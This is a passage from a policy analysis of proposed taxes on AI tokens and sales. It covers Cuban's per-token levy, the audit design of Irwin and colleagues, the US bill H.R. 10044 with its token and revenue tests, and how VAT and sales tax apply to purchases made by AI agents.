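| Khmer | At most 3.4 times (Google) | About 13 times (Mistral) |

The Bengali figures come from Roy, Roy and Patel's *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), the Marathi figures from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), and the Khmer figures from *M-GATE* (2026). Under a fixed tax per token, a Cambodian shop using Khmer would pay up to 13 times as much tax as a shop using English for the same conversation. A percentage surcharge would produce the same gap if both shops paid the same price per token, because the Cambodian shop's bill before tax would also be up to 13 times as high.

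The alphabet also affects the token count. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi takes 4.8 times as many tokens as English, but Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, takes 1.4 times as many. Some customers could cut their tax by writing in Hinglish instead of Hindi.

Companies also change their tokenizers. *M-GATE* found that Claude 4.7 and 4.8 average about 3.1 characters of English per token, while the other tokenizers it tested, including the one in earlier Claude models, average 4.2 to 4.8. The same text therefore has 35% to 55% more tokens, and with a fixed charge per token, the tax would rise by as much. A company could instead lower its tax by turning common phrases into single tokens. Irwin and colleagues welcome this incentive because processing fewer tokens can use less energy. But merging phrases this way is also a form of bundling, since it lowers the tax without changing the text the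 customer gets.

Outsiders can't easily check token counts. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* notes that Anthropic and Google publish no tokenizer for Claude or Gemini. An auditor with the full text of a conversation would therefore still depend on the company for the number of tokens.

Often the auditor wouldn't have all the text either. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies show customers only a summary of it but bill for all of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a reply with 2,624 reasoning tokens. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) asked eight models to express feelings in emojis. Grok-4-Fast used an average of 295 tokens to produce fewer than three emojis, while the others used 1.4 to 4.4 tokens per emoji. The paper attributes the gap to hidden reasoning.

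Tokens are an unreliable measure of electricity use as well, which is a problem for Cuban's plan. Computers in a data center usually write replies to many customers at once. To add one token to each reply, the computer reads the model from its memory once for the whole group, and then reads a separate record for each customer. Aun and colleagues describe the work per token as:

work per token = work to read the model / number of customers served together + work to read one customer's record

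Suppose reading the model takes 8 units of work and reading a customer's record takes 1. A token written for one customer alone takes 9 units, but if eight customers share the computer, they split the work of reading the model and each token takes 2. Aun and colleagues prove that a meter that adds up charges request by request and ignores how busy the computer is cannot match the true cost exactly. In their simulations, a flat charge per token was off from customers' costs by a factor of 7.4. Charging by a unit weighted for the model and the length of the text reduced the error to a factor of 2.4.

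A law could adopt a standard unit of this kind if the industry agreed on one. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced a new body to set open standards for the costs of AI, whose members include leading AI developers. If a tax relied on its standards, the companies that owed the tax would help define what was taxable.

### What 50 cents per million adds to the price

Cuban's rate of 50 cents per million tokens is a small fraction of some current prices and a multiple of others. The table shows it as a share of the prices in OpenAI's list for developers, OpenAI's rate card for business customers and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

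| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 (500%) | $0.01 (5,000%) | $0.50 (100%) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 (25%) | $0.10 (500%) | $10.00 (5%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 (6%) | $0.20 (250%) | $40.00 (1%) |

The tax is heaviest on cached (stored) input, which is most of what agents read. In the printer errand, the agent reads 100,000 new tokens and 4.95 million cached ones, and writes 50,000. If every model used the same number of tokens, the bill would be about 8 cents with Luna and $3.79 with Fable 5.2, excluding any fee for storing text.

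| Tax | With GPT-6 Luna | With Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per million, on all tokens | $2.55 | $2.55 |
| 50 cents per million, without cached input | 7.5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 10% of the bill | 0.8 cents | 38 cents |
| 3% of the bill | 0.3 cents | 11 cents |

If Cuban's tax applies to all tokens, it is 30 times the cost of running Luna. He hopes it will encourage caching, but taxing cached and new tokens alike gives companies no extra reason to cache. Exempting cached tokens would fix that but lose 97% of the revenue from this errand. Cuban also wants companies to send more work to efficient models. A fixed charge weakens their incentive to do so, because it raises Luna's input price from 10 to 60 cents and Fable's from $8 to $8.50. Fable's input then costs 14 times as much as Luna's instead of 80 times.

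As token prices fall, a fixed tax becomes a larger share of the price. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% by September. The price of new input fell from $1 per million tokens to 20 cents. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at half the price of the model it replaced, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would have been 50% of the price of new input when GPT-5.6 Luna came out, 250% after the cut and 500% for its successor.

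The average price is also falling. Roytburg cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that US businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in September. Cuban's tax would have risen from 43% of the average price to 74% in six months. For OpenAI's customers, who paid 48 cents, it would have more than doubled the cost.

Congress could lower the rate as prices fell, but then revenue would grow only if use grew faster than prices dropped. The AI Daily Brief summarizes a critique of Cuban's plan by David Friedman, who believes token prices have fallen by a factor of about 200 a year. At that pace, a fixed charge that began at 5% of the price would reach 1,000% within a year. Ramp's figures show a much slower fall, perhaps because businesses keep moving to newer and better models instead of buying the same quality for less.

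A percentage surcharge adjusts automatically, but it works only if the price reflects everything the customer gives in exchange. Tunguz (2026), an investor, describes a Meta model that costs $1.25 per million input tokens if the customer's data stays private and 10 cents if Meta may train on it. A 10% surcharge raises 12.5 cents per million tokens in the first case and 1 cent in the second, although the model does the same work. In the second case, the customer also provides data, which the surcharge doesn't tax.

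Bundles cause a similar problem. Aun and colleagues note that Chinese mobile operators sell monthly token allowances, and that China Telecom puts tokens, connectivity and security into one subscription. Someone would have to decide how much of the subscription is for AI.

Token prices might also disappear from invoices. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay for completed work, and told an investor conference in September, "I would love to get us away from token-counting." For now OpenAI is moving the other way, having replaced prices per message with prices per token on its business rate card. If it stopped charging by the token, a tax on token charges would have nothing to tax, but Amodei's levy on revenue would still work.

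### Three audits

Irwin and colleagues worry that an AI company might underreport its token use to the government. They propose that the cloud provider, which owns the computers that run the model, check the company's figures, calculate the tax and report it to the government. This process would have up to three stages.

1. The cloud provider first checks from the outside. It already records how much computing each customer uses and for what kind of work. A law would require it to log tokens too, in a way that protects users' privacy, and the tax authority would compare its logs with the AI company's reports.
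2. If that fails, the government charges the company for an assumed number of tokens, based on the average for that type of model. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date and set separate ones for different languages. Irwin and colleagues borrow this idea from the "norm taxes" of resource-rich countries such as Norway.
3. If the second stage also fails, outside auditors inspect the company's systems and see how the model produces its replies. The authors want this only as a backstop, because companies guard that information closely.

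They concede that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so inspectors would currently have to go inside every company. Their "high" rating for the token tax's auditability, the same grade they give a corporate tax, therefore seems generous. *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, INET Oxford's announcement of an October talk by Irwin, acknowledges in its abstract that many technical, economic and legal questions remain unanswered.

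The first stage is hard because the cloud provider can see that a computer is working but not necessarily the tokens. Several research groups have studied whether outsiders can catch misreported counts. They generally find this difficult without access to the model, and the checks they propose often need the company's cooperation. Most of this work, including *CoIn* (2025), aims to protect customers from inflated bills, whereas a tax authority worries about counts that are too low, which no customer would complain about. Irwin and colleagues suggest watermarks in the text, or secure areas on the chip that could certify the count while the model runs. They also want the same rules to apply to a company that owns both the model and the cloud, as Google does, although such a company would be checking itself.

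An assumed rate works best when most uses are alike, but agents' tasks vary widely. Among the agent tasks in an earlier study, the largest used about 160 times as many tokens as the smallest. Suppose the official average for a coding agent is 1 million tokens per task and one company's agents actually use 3 million. The company can report 1 million, leaving two thirds of its tokens untaxed, and the government has no evidence against it. A company whose agents use half a million tokens per task could be taxed on twice what it used if it can't prove its count.

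Much of this is unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the bill. In the paper's example, the company owes 10% of what it bills, and an auditor can check that against invoices and bank deposits without knowing how many tokens anyone used. A company that hides tokens from the government but charges customers for them still has the revenue in its accounts. Counting tokens would be necessary only if different tokens were taxed at different rates, or if the company sold them bundled with other things.

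Irwin and colleagues admit that none of the three stages covers a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, because there is no sale and no cloud provider. They suggest research into an international registry of advanced AI chips and into hardware that reports how owners use the chips. Cuban exempts such models, which simplifies the administration of his tax but also makes it easier to avoid.

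### Does it matter where tokens are billed?

Irwin and colleagues argue that a token tax is harder to avoid by moving abroad than other taxes on AI. The tax is owed where the customer is, so if an AI company serves users in Greece from computers in Ireland, Greece collects the tax. This is an advantage over France's charge on cancelled orders, which traders escaped by operating from abroad. But customers can still change where they are billed.

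One way to avoid a token tax is to buy from a foreign reseller. AI companies already sell through many channels. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on its own platform, on three large cloud services and in other marketplaces. *GPT-6 Astra Price* (Maren, 2026) shows how customers of CometAPI, a reseller, use OpenAI's models with a CometAPI key. Suppose Greece charges 10% on tokens billed to Greek customers, and a law firm in Athens buys €100,000 worth a year. If the firm instead buys from a reseller that adds a 2% markup and is based in a country without the tax, it pays €2,000 in markup rather than €10,000 in tax, saving €8,000. The AI company's records correctly show a sale to a foreign reseller.

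Greece could require the reseller to register and pay the tax on its sales to Greeks, but it would first have to find the reseller. The AI company could help by refusing to supply unregistered resellers, though it would have little reason to unless the law made it liable for their tax.

Large companies don't need a reseller. A Greek shipping group could have its subsidiary in Singapore sign the contract and receive the bills, while staff in Athens use the account. The subsidiary would then charge its parent for "IT services", which might include tokens, software and technical support. Tax authorities already examine such charges when they tax profits, so they could look for tokens too, but they would still have to work out how much of the charge was for AI used in Greece.

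If the tax applied only to consumers, as Irwin and colleagues want, businesses would have no reason to use either method. But then a company that replaced its clerks with agents would not pay the tax.

The audit design is poorly suited to a tax collected by the customer's country. Greece can require a Greek company to let auditors inspect its records, but it has little power over a cloud provider whose computers are in Virginia. Irwin and colleagues hope that the tax will help countries with few data centers and no large AI companies, yet these countries would depend most on foreign governments and companies to check the counts. Ansell seems right to expect that the tax would need international cooperation.

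### Critics and replies

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, called Cuban's proposal a tax on US companies that would make foreign models more attractive. Friedman similarly argues that a tax on American providers works like a subsidy for foreign ones.

So far few businesses have left the big US providers. Only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. That figure could understate the risk, because it counts every business equally, however many tokens it uses. According to Roytburg, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. They spend about $7,200 per employee a month. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would owe $8.6 million a year under a 10% surcharge, which could pay for a lot of computing on its own machines.

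Customers also switch readily between models to save money. The leading models' share of use on Ramp's platform fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September, as companies steered their staff toward cheaper ones. These companies were moving between taxable models, so the shift doesn't prove that businesses would take the larger step of running their own. But a fixed charge equal to three quarters of the average price would give them a much stronger reason to try.

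Friedman's other main objection is that tokens are a poor proxy for value. A million tokens can produce spam or a valuable legal analysis, and the tax is the same. Supporters reply that providers already meter tokens, while nobody can directly observe the value of an AI's work. A percentage surcharge partly meets the objection, because customers presumably pay for an expensive model only when the work is worth it. But if the spam and the legal analysis come from the same model and use the same number of tokens, the tax on them is still the same.

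A tax on tokens, like a tax on computation, can fall even when AI replaces as much human work as before. Irwin and colleagues, who prefer a token tax, rightly raise this problem with taxing computation. If an AI company halves the computing needed to write 1,000 tokens of website code, a computation tax falls by half, while a token tax stays the same. But if a new tokenizer or a shorter chain of reasoning lets a model produce the same website with 600 tokens, the token tax falls by 40%.

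Some critics object to any special tax on AI. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, a US think tank, compares such a tax to one meant to slow 19th-century railroads and warns that countries that adopt new technology slowly tend to fall behind. He prefers a broad consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood, in their paper for Brookings, answer that a token tax on final users is a consumption tax and doesn't discourage companies from investing in AI. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, replies that a token tax that exempts business use is just a sales tax; the two sides' remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call it.

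The timing is also disputed. Irwin and colleagues would pass the law early but start collecting only once AI produces transformative growth or profits, so that the tax doesn't hold back a young industry. Weinberg wants to start collecting now, before most of the job losses occur, so that the money is available when workers need it. Charging a low rate now would at least show whether the tax can be collected.

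Irwin and colleagues answer the complaint that three stages of audits would be a bureaucratic nightmare by saying that the cost would be small compared with the revenue governments stand to lose as AI replaces workers. It would be more useful to compare the cost with the revenue from the token tax itself, which they don't estimate.

Luckey also warned that the government would build a system to track all AI use and punish people who didn't report theirs. A percentage tax on large AI companies' sales wouldn't require such tracking, since the companies' accounts would be enough to calculate the tax. The danger is greater if a government tries to tax models that companies and individuals run for themselves, because it would have to know who owns the chips and how they use them.

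## The US bill to tax tokens by value

A bill in Congress would calculate an AI company's tax in two ways, from its token use and from its sales, and charge the larger amount. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026. Two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, cosponsored it, and Ro Khanna joined two weeks later.

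The House sent the bill to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the official record. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Who would pay, and at what rate

The tax would apply to foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. Certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to these models would pay it, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

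According to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. That definition could cover part of a word or a whole page. The vagueness matters less than it would for a fixed charge per token, because the bill taxes the tokens' value. If a company makes its tokens twice as large and charges twice as much for each, the total tax stays the same.

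The rates start at 2% of the tokens' value and 3% of the company's sales. Both rise when the U-4 unemployment rate goes above 5%. U-4 also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there is none for them. The government already publishes this rate, so it can set the tax without anyone having to prove that AI caused any particular job loss. But the tax would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which might cover a pandemic but perhaps not an ordinary recession.

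The tax would apply to transactions starting one year after the bill became law. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Labor Department agency, which would give grants to create jobs.

### The larger of two amounts

Each year, a company would make two calculations:

token test = 2% × F, where F is the market value of the tokens processed

revenue test = 3% × C, where C is what the company was paid for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies

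The token test gives the larger amount, and therefore applies, when 0.02F > 0.03C. This happens when the tokens' value (F) is more than 1.5 times what the company received for them (C).

| What the company provides | Value of tokens (F) | Payment (C) | Token test | Revenue test | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold at the market price | $100 | $100 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Monthly subscription, heavily used | $60 | $20 | $1.20 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
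| Free chatbot | $1 | Nothing | 2 cents | Nothing | 2 cents |
| The first two together | $160 | $120 | $3.20 | $3.60 | $3.60 |

Casar told the New York Times that the revenue test is meant to stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token," in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. The test would also protect the tax if companies stopped charging by the token, as OpenAI's finance chief would like.

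The token test limits what companies can save by bundling. Suppose a company sells a $50 office software package that includes AI tokens worth $10. If it sold the tokens separately, it would owe 30 cents. If it instead claimed that the AI is free and the whole $50 is for the other software, it would still owe 20 cents under the token test. Bundling can therefore cut the tax by at most a third. The same minimum applies if two AI companies let each other use their models for free.

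The two sides could still argue over the office package, because the tax authority might treat the whole $50 as payment for AI and ask for $1.50 in tax. The token test sets a minimum tax, but it doesn't determine how much of a bundle's price is for AI.

The last row of the table shows another weakness. If the company compares its totals for the year, its full-price sales can offset its cheap subscriptions. The tax on the first two rows is $4.20 if calculated separately, but $3.60 if calculated together. When subscribers use tokens worth three times what they pay, the token test applies only if subscriptions bring in more than a quarter of the company's revenue. A company that sold only subscriptions could therefore reduce its tax by merging with one that sold tokens at full price.

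Because the bill uses yearly totals, it is also no longer a transaction-level tax. No single call, payment or token creates a tax debt, and a company doesn't know which test it will face until the end of the year. The bill is closer to a digital services tax, which a few large companies calculate from their accounts, so it is much easier to collect than a levy on each payment an agent makes.

### What is an unsold token worth?

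The token test requires a market value for tokens that nobody bought separately, such as those used through a subscription or a free chatbot. The Treasury would write the rules with the Commerce and Labor departments. An AI company's own price list is the natural place to start, but the value depends on which listed price is used.

In the printer errand, most of the input is stored input, which Anthropic sells for much less than new input. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the errand's tokens are worth $3.79, and the token test gives about 8 cents. If officials valued all input at the price of new input, the tokens would be worth $42.40 and the test would give 85 cents. The rules would therefore need a separate value for each type of token, and companies would need to log each type separately.

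It is also unclear whether the market value of discounted tokens is the negotiated price or the list price. If a large customer negotiates a price of $60 for tokens listed at $100, the AI company owes $1.80 under the revenue test if the negotiated price is the market value, or $2 under the token test if the list price is. The difference is larger for steeper discounts. Meta, for example, charges customers who share their data 10 cents per million input tokens instead of $1.25. The tax per million tokens is then 0.3 cents under the revenue test, but 2.5 cents under the token test if officials use the full price. In that case, the token test would tax some of the value that customers provide as data.

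A company could also reduce its tax by lowering its list price. If the company with the $20 subscription halved its list price, the subscriber's tokens would be worth $30 instead of $60, and the tax would fall from $1.20 to 60 cents. But the company would lose money on every token it sold at the list price, so this would make sense only if it sold few tokens that way.

Some models have no public price, for example because a company uses them only for its own research. Tax authorities face the same problem when related companies trade with each other, and they often use either the price of a comparable product or the cost plus a normal profit. The two methods could give very different results. Suppose a million tokens cost $2 to produce, and a comparable public model sells a million for $10. Adding a 10% profit to the cost values the tokens at $2.20, so the token test gives 4.4 cents, while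 using the comparable price gives 20 cents. The company would argue against the comparable price on the grounds that no other model is like its own.

### Models used inside a company

Unlike a levy on agents' payments, H.R. 10044 would cover the work that a bank's agents do inside the bank, as long as the bank bought its tokens from a taxed AI company. The bank's payments for tokens would be part of that company's sales, and the company would owe the tax without knowing what the agents did.

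AI companies also use their own models. A search company, for example, might use its model to write summaries above its search results without charging anyone for the tokens. If the law counts those tokens as processed, they increase F but not C, and they increase the tax only once F exceeds 1.5 times C. A company that sells $2 billion worth of tokens at full price could therefore use another $1 billion worth itself and still owe only the $60 million due on its sales.

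Companies in the same group could try to reduce the tax by trading at artificial prices. Suppose an AI developer charges its sister company $10 million for tokens that an outsider would buy for $100 million. If officials accept the invoice, the revenue test gives $300,000, but the token test still gives $2 million. If they replace the invoice price with the market price, the revenue test gives $3 million. Osmonbekov reports that the revenue test covers only certain dealings with affiliated companies, so much would depend on how those dealings are defined.

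The hardest part of the bill to administer is its treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that deploys such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This addresses a gap in Cuban's plan, which exempts open-weight models.

But a tax inspector would have to find these companies, which may have no contract with any AI developer, and then establish why their workforce costs fell. Proving that a machine displaced a worker is already difficult, and "workforce costs" may cover more than jobs. For example, a company could use a model to reduce overtime or replace a contractor.

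The tax owed would often be too small to justify the inquiry. Suppose an insurer uses an open-weight model to process 200,000 claims a year at 50,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total. If other companies sell access to the same model for 50 cents per million tokens, the insurer's tokens are worth $5,000 and its tax is $100. The model might have replaced several clerks who earned $60,000 each. No inspector would examine the insurer's staffing decisions for $100, so the rule would probably work only for very large companies.

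### What an auditor would need

Rep. Greg Casar argued in an earlier op-ed, published by his office, that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. This argument works well for tokens sold by the unit, but the bill also requires several other kinds of evidence.

| What the auditor has to establish | Main records | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for AI services | Invoices, contracts, bank deposits | Yes, from customers and banks |
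| Dealings with related companies | Contracts and prices within the group | Partly, from the other company's accounts |
| Tokens processed, including free and internal use | Logs of new input, stored input and output for each model | Only roughly, from the computing used |
| Market value of those tokens | Dated price lists, discounts, production costs | Partly, from competitors' prices |
| Exempt research and nonprofit use | Customers' status and stated purpose | Their status, but not always their purpose |
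| Open-weight models used to cut workforce costs | Server logs, payroll, staffing plans | Payroll, but not the reason for a cut |

Token counts are hard to check, but the auditor wouldn't always need an exact one. Suppose a company has $10 billion in AI sales and reports tokens worth $11 billion. The token test applies only above $15 billion, so the true value could be a third higher than reported without changing the tax, and the auditor could concentrate on the sales figures. The auditor would need to check token logs carefully mainly for companies with many free users, cheap subscriptions or heavy internal use.

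### What economists say about the bill and its rivals

In an article published the day after Casar introduced his bill, Gordon and Patel argue that no AI tax proposed so far is likely to raise enough to change the path of the national debt. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. Gordon and Patel cite a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner in which AI speeds up growth and improves the budget in every scenario, but debt still reaches about 126% of GDP in the best one. Debt would fall below its current share of GDP only if the government taxed the resulting capital income, such as profits and capital gains, at ordinary rates. Gordon and Patel would therefore strengthen taxes on capital income instead of adopting an AI tax.

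All the bill's revenue would pay for the new agency and its grants rather than reduce the debt, so a fairer question is how many jobs the tax could fund. The bill requires full-time jobs with health coverage and paid leave, which might cost $75,000 each. If the taxed companies sold $100 billion of AI services a year and the revenue test raised $3 billion, the tax would pay for 40,000 jobs at that cost. A rise of one percentage point in US unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and hiring all of them would cost nearly $130 billion a year.

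Supporters accept that the tax may raise little at first. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in the sponsors' announcement that it would raise little if Silicon Valley was wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. If Silicon Valley is right, AI sales and the tax rate would both be higher. But at the starting rate, sales would have to grow more than fortyfold to pay for those 1.7 million jobs, so whether the tax can pay for them depends heavily on how fast the rate rises.

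Gordon and Patel also object that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and that its cost spreads through the economy when businesses use AI to make other things. In their Brookings article, Korinek and Lockwood propose separating AI sold as a final service from AI used in production. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which would probably owe the tax. H.R. 10044 would tax sales to businesses as well as consumers, and could tax the same access more than once. If an AI developer sells access to a cloud company for $90, the cloud company resells it for $100, and both sales are taxable, the two companies would owe a total of $5.70 unless the rules give a credit for tax already paid.

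Critics of the bill would mostly prefer to tax profits. Casar answers, in the excerpts on TaxProf Blog, that taxing AI directly means taxing "something that would grow as unemployment grows", whereas a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI. This is only partly convincing, because as token prices fall, a company might replace more workers while spending less on AI, which would shrink the tax base.

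The sponsors have a better argument about timing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali, who supported Casar's plan in the sponsors' announcement. A tax on sales would collect from them now, while a windfall profits tax may not raise substantial revenue for years, as Gordon and Patel acknowledge. But Ramzanali also notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A 3% tax would need $2.5 trillion in AI sales to raise as much. Congress couldn't recover the full $75 billion, and not all of it relates to AI, but reducing those breaks might raise more than the bill would.

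Economists disagree about whether the tax code favors machines over workers. The sponsors say their tax would help offset a tax break for automation. Wamhoff and colleagues at ITEP, a left-leaning research institute, would change the equipment deduction rules to treat AI and labor about equally. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) rejects the claim that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labor.

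Even if the sponsors are right, the starting rate would barely affect a company's decision to automate. Suppose an AI agent costs $20,000 a year and does the work of a clerk who earns $60,000. If the AI company passes on the full 3%, the agent costs $600 more. The employer's payroll tax on the clerk, at 7.65%, is $4,590. The AI tax would offset about an eighth of the payroll tax, and the agent would still be far cheaper than the clerk.

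Other Democrats have proposed taxing data centers. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge a cent for each kilowatt-hour used by data centers with a capacity of more than one megawatt, and expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing data center operators' gross receipts and ending several of their tax breaks. Electricity use is much easier to measure than the market value of unsold tokens, but it is a weaker indicator of whether AI is replacing workers.

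The Tax Foundation warns that Wyden's plan to limit deductions for data centers could push investment overseas, and Leddy reports that its economists would rather tax the resulting profits. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about driving data centers abroad, but he supports ending the industry's subsidies and expects companies to build them anyway. This concern would apply less to H.R. 10044 if the tax depended on where the customers were, because companies couldn't reduce the tax by moving their computers.

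The Tax Foundation has also advised lawmakers not to design taxes for "outlandish AI technology scenarios". Casar's bill partly meets this objection by starting with low rates and raising them only if unemployment rises. But higher rates would also give companies more reason to avoid the tax. At a 3% rate, a company that spends $10 million a year on AI would save at most $300,000 in tax by switching to an open-weight model on its own servers, probably too little to cover the extra staff and equipment. At 20%, it could save up to $2 million, unless the government could prove that it was using the model to cut workforce costs.

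## Value-added and sales taxes on what agents buy

Even if Congress never passes a new tax on AI, existing taxes already apply to much of what agents buy. When a household's agent orders a printer, the shop owes the same tax as if a person had ordered it. Most US states have a sales tax, and about 170 countries have a value-added tax (VAT), according to Bloomberg Government.

Neither value-added tax nor sales tax requires officials to recognize an agent. VATupdate's *Agentic Commerce and EU VAT Compliance* (2025) explains that an AI agent has no legal status under EU VAT law and can't be the buyer. The sale is between the seller and whoever the agent is buying for.

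Ordinary shopping by AI agents could also become a much larger tax base than small payments between machines. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026) cites a McKinsey forecast that they could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of sales a year by 2030. The forecast may be far too high, but even 1% of the lower figure would be about 100 times the highest count of x402 payments.

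### How VAT credits work

Suppose a data company sells property records to an analyst for €40. The analyst sells a valuation to a website for €70, and the website sells a report to a home buyer for €100. These prices exclude 20% VAT. Each firm charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT it paid on its purchases.

| Seller | Price before VAT | VAT charged | VAT reclaimed | Paid to the government |
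|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data company | €40 | €8 | Nothing | €8 |
| Analyst | €70 | €14 | €8 | €6 |
| Website | €100 | €20 | €14 | €6 |

The government receives €20 in total. The home buyer pays €120 and can't reclaim any of the tax, so the buyer bears all of it if the firms' prices before VAT stay the same.

If one company owned all three businesses, the government would still receive €20. So VAT, unlike a tax on every payment, gives companies no reason to merge their agents. Small mistakes between businesses also tend to correct themselves. If the analyst forgets to charge the website €14 in VAT, the website has nothing to reclaim and pays the government the full €20.

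The credits also create a risk of fraud. A dishonest analyst could buy the records from another EU country without paying VAT, charge the website €14 in VAT and disappear with the money. The website could still reclaim the €14 if it didn't know about the fraud. Criminals did this with carbon permits in 2008 and 2009 because they could trade them many times a day without shipping anything, and data can be traded the same way.

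Sellers charge US sales tax to the final buyer, with no chain of credits. A firm that buys goods to resell gives its supplier a certificate and pays no tax. But firms often pay sales tax on equipment and software for their own use, so the tax can cascade.

### Digital services from abroad

A consumer in the EU owes the VAT of their own country on a digital service, even if the seller is in California. The seller usually needs two pieces of evidence that agree on where the customer is, such as a billing address, an IP address or the country of the customer's bank, though small EU sellers can rely on one piece.

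An agent on a rented server weakens this evidence of the buyer's location, as it does for digital services taxes, and VATupdate warns that some consumers may use agents to evade tax. VAT is 27% in Hungary and 17% in Luxembourg, so a consumer in Hungary whose agent claimed to be in Luxembourg would save €2 on a subscription that costs €20 before tax. This would be difficult if the consumer paid with a Hungarian bank card, but if they paid with a stablecoin, the seller might have nothing to check the agent's claim against.

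A company that gives a foreign seller its VAT number pays the seller no VAT. Instead, it reports the tax on its own return and usually reclaims it there. The seller can check in an EU database that the number is valid, but this doesn't prove that the agent placing the order works for that company.

Foreign sellers can register for VAT in one EU country, instead of every country where they have customers, and deal with one tax authority in one language. The European Commission's *Report on the application of the VAT e-commerce package for 2024* (2025) describes this system, called the one-stop shop. Businesses declared €38.8 billion in VAT through it in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *VAT on e-commerce*. About 193,000 businesses had registered by the end of the year.

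The EU scheme most relevant to AI covers services that companies outside the EU sell to consumers. It brought in €3.2 billion in 2025. In 2024, its 5,628 registered sellers declared €2.8 billion, an average of about €500,000 each. A scheme that works for sellers of this size might not work for anonymous sellers that take in a few dollars a month.

These totals don't show how much VAT sellers failed to declare. For small parcels, the law firm Garrigues cites European Commission figures suggesting that sellers registered in the import scheme account for about 93% of e-commerce parcels. Registration doesn't prove that a seller declares the right value, but customs officers can open a parcel and check. They can't do this for a digital purchase such as a price history, because it doesn't pass through customs.

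The EU has also used the customs system to collect a per-unit charge. Since July 2026, it has charged a temporary duty of €3 per item on imports in small parcels, according to the European Commission. The duty is 60% of the price of a €5 phone case but 3% of the price of a €100 jacket.

### Why platforms collect for their sellers

Tax authorities found it hard to supervise thousands of foreign sellers, while the online platforms those sellers used already knew who had bought what and on what terms. Briselius (2025), in *AI agents as Intermediaries*, explains that EU law therefore treats some platforms as "deemed suppliers", as if they had bought the product from the seller and resold it to the customer. These platforms must charge VAT even if they never owned the product.

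*The Intermediary Collection Model in the European VAT System* describes how the EU applied this idea to platforms for digital services, then to online sales of goods, and most recently to short-term rentals and rides in the sharing economy. De Winter (2026), in *VAT in the Digital Age*, gives an official estimate that this last extension would bring in an extra €24 billion to €66 billion from 2023 to 2032. Finance ministers approved the reform only in March 2025, so revenue in that period will probably be lower.

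For goods, the EU rule covers only imports worth up to €150 and goods of any value that a seller based outside the EU sells to consumers from stock inside it. In other cases, the shop charges its own VAT. US state rules are broader. Once a platform's sales in a state exceed a threshold, it must usually collect tax on all taxable sales it handles there, including those by local shops.

### When does an agent's operator have to collect?

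An AI agent can't owe tax, but the company that operates it can. The result depends on how the agent makes the purchase.

| How the purchase works | Who collects VAT on goods covered by the EU platform rule | Who collects US sales tax |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the customer to the shop's checkout | The shop | Usually the shop |
| The customer confirms in the agent's app, and the money goes straight to the shop | Probably the operator, though lawyers disagree | Depends on the state |
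| The operator takes the customer's money and pays the shop | The operator | Usually the operator |
| The operator buys the goods and resells them | The operator, as an ordinary seller | The operator, as an ordinary seller |

Under the EU rule, a platform counts as facilitating a sale if it brings a buyer and seller together and they complete the sale through it. It avoids this status only if it has no direct or indirect role in setting any of the terms of the sale, in authorizing the charge, or in ordering or delivery.

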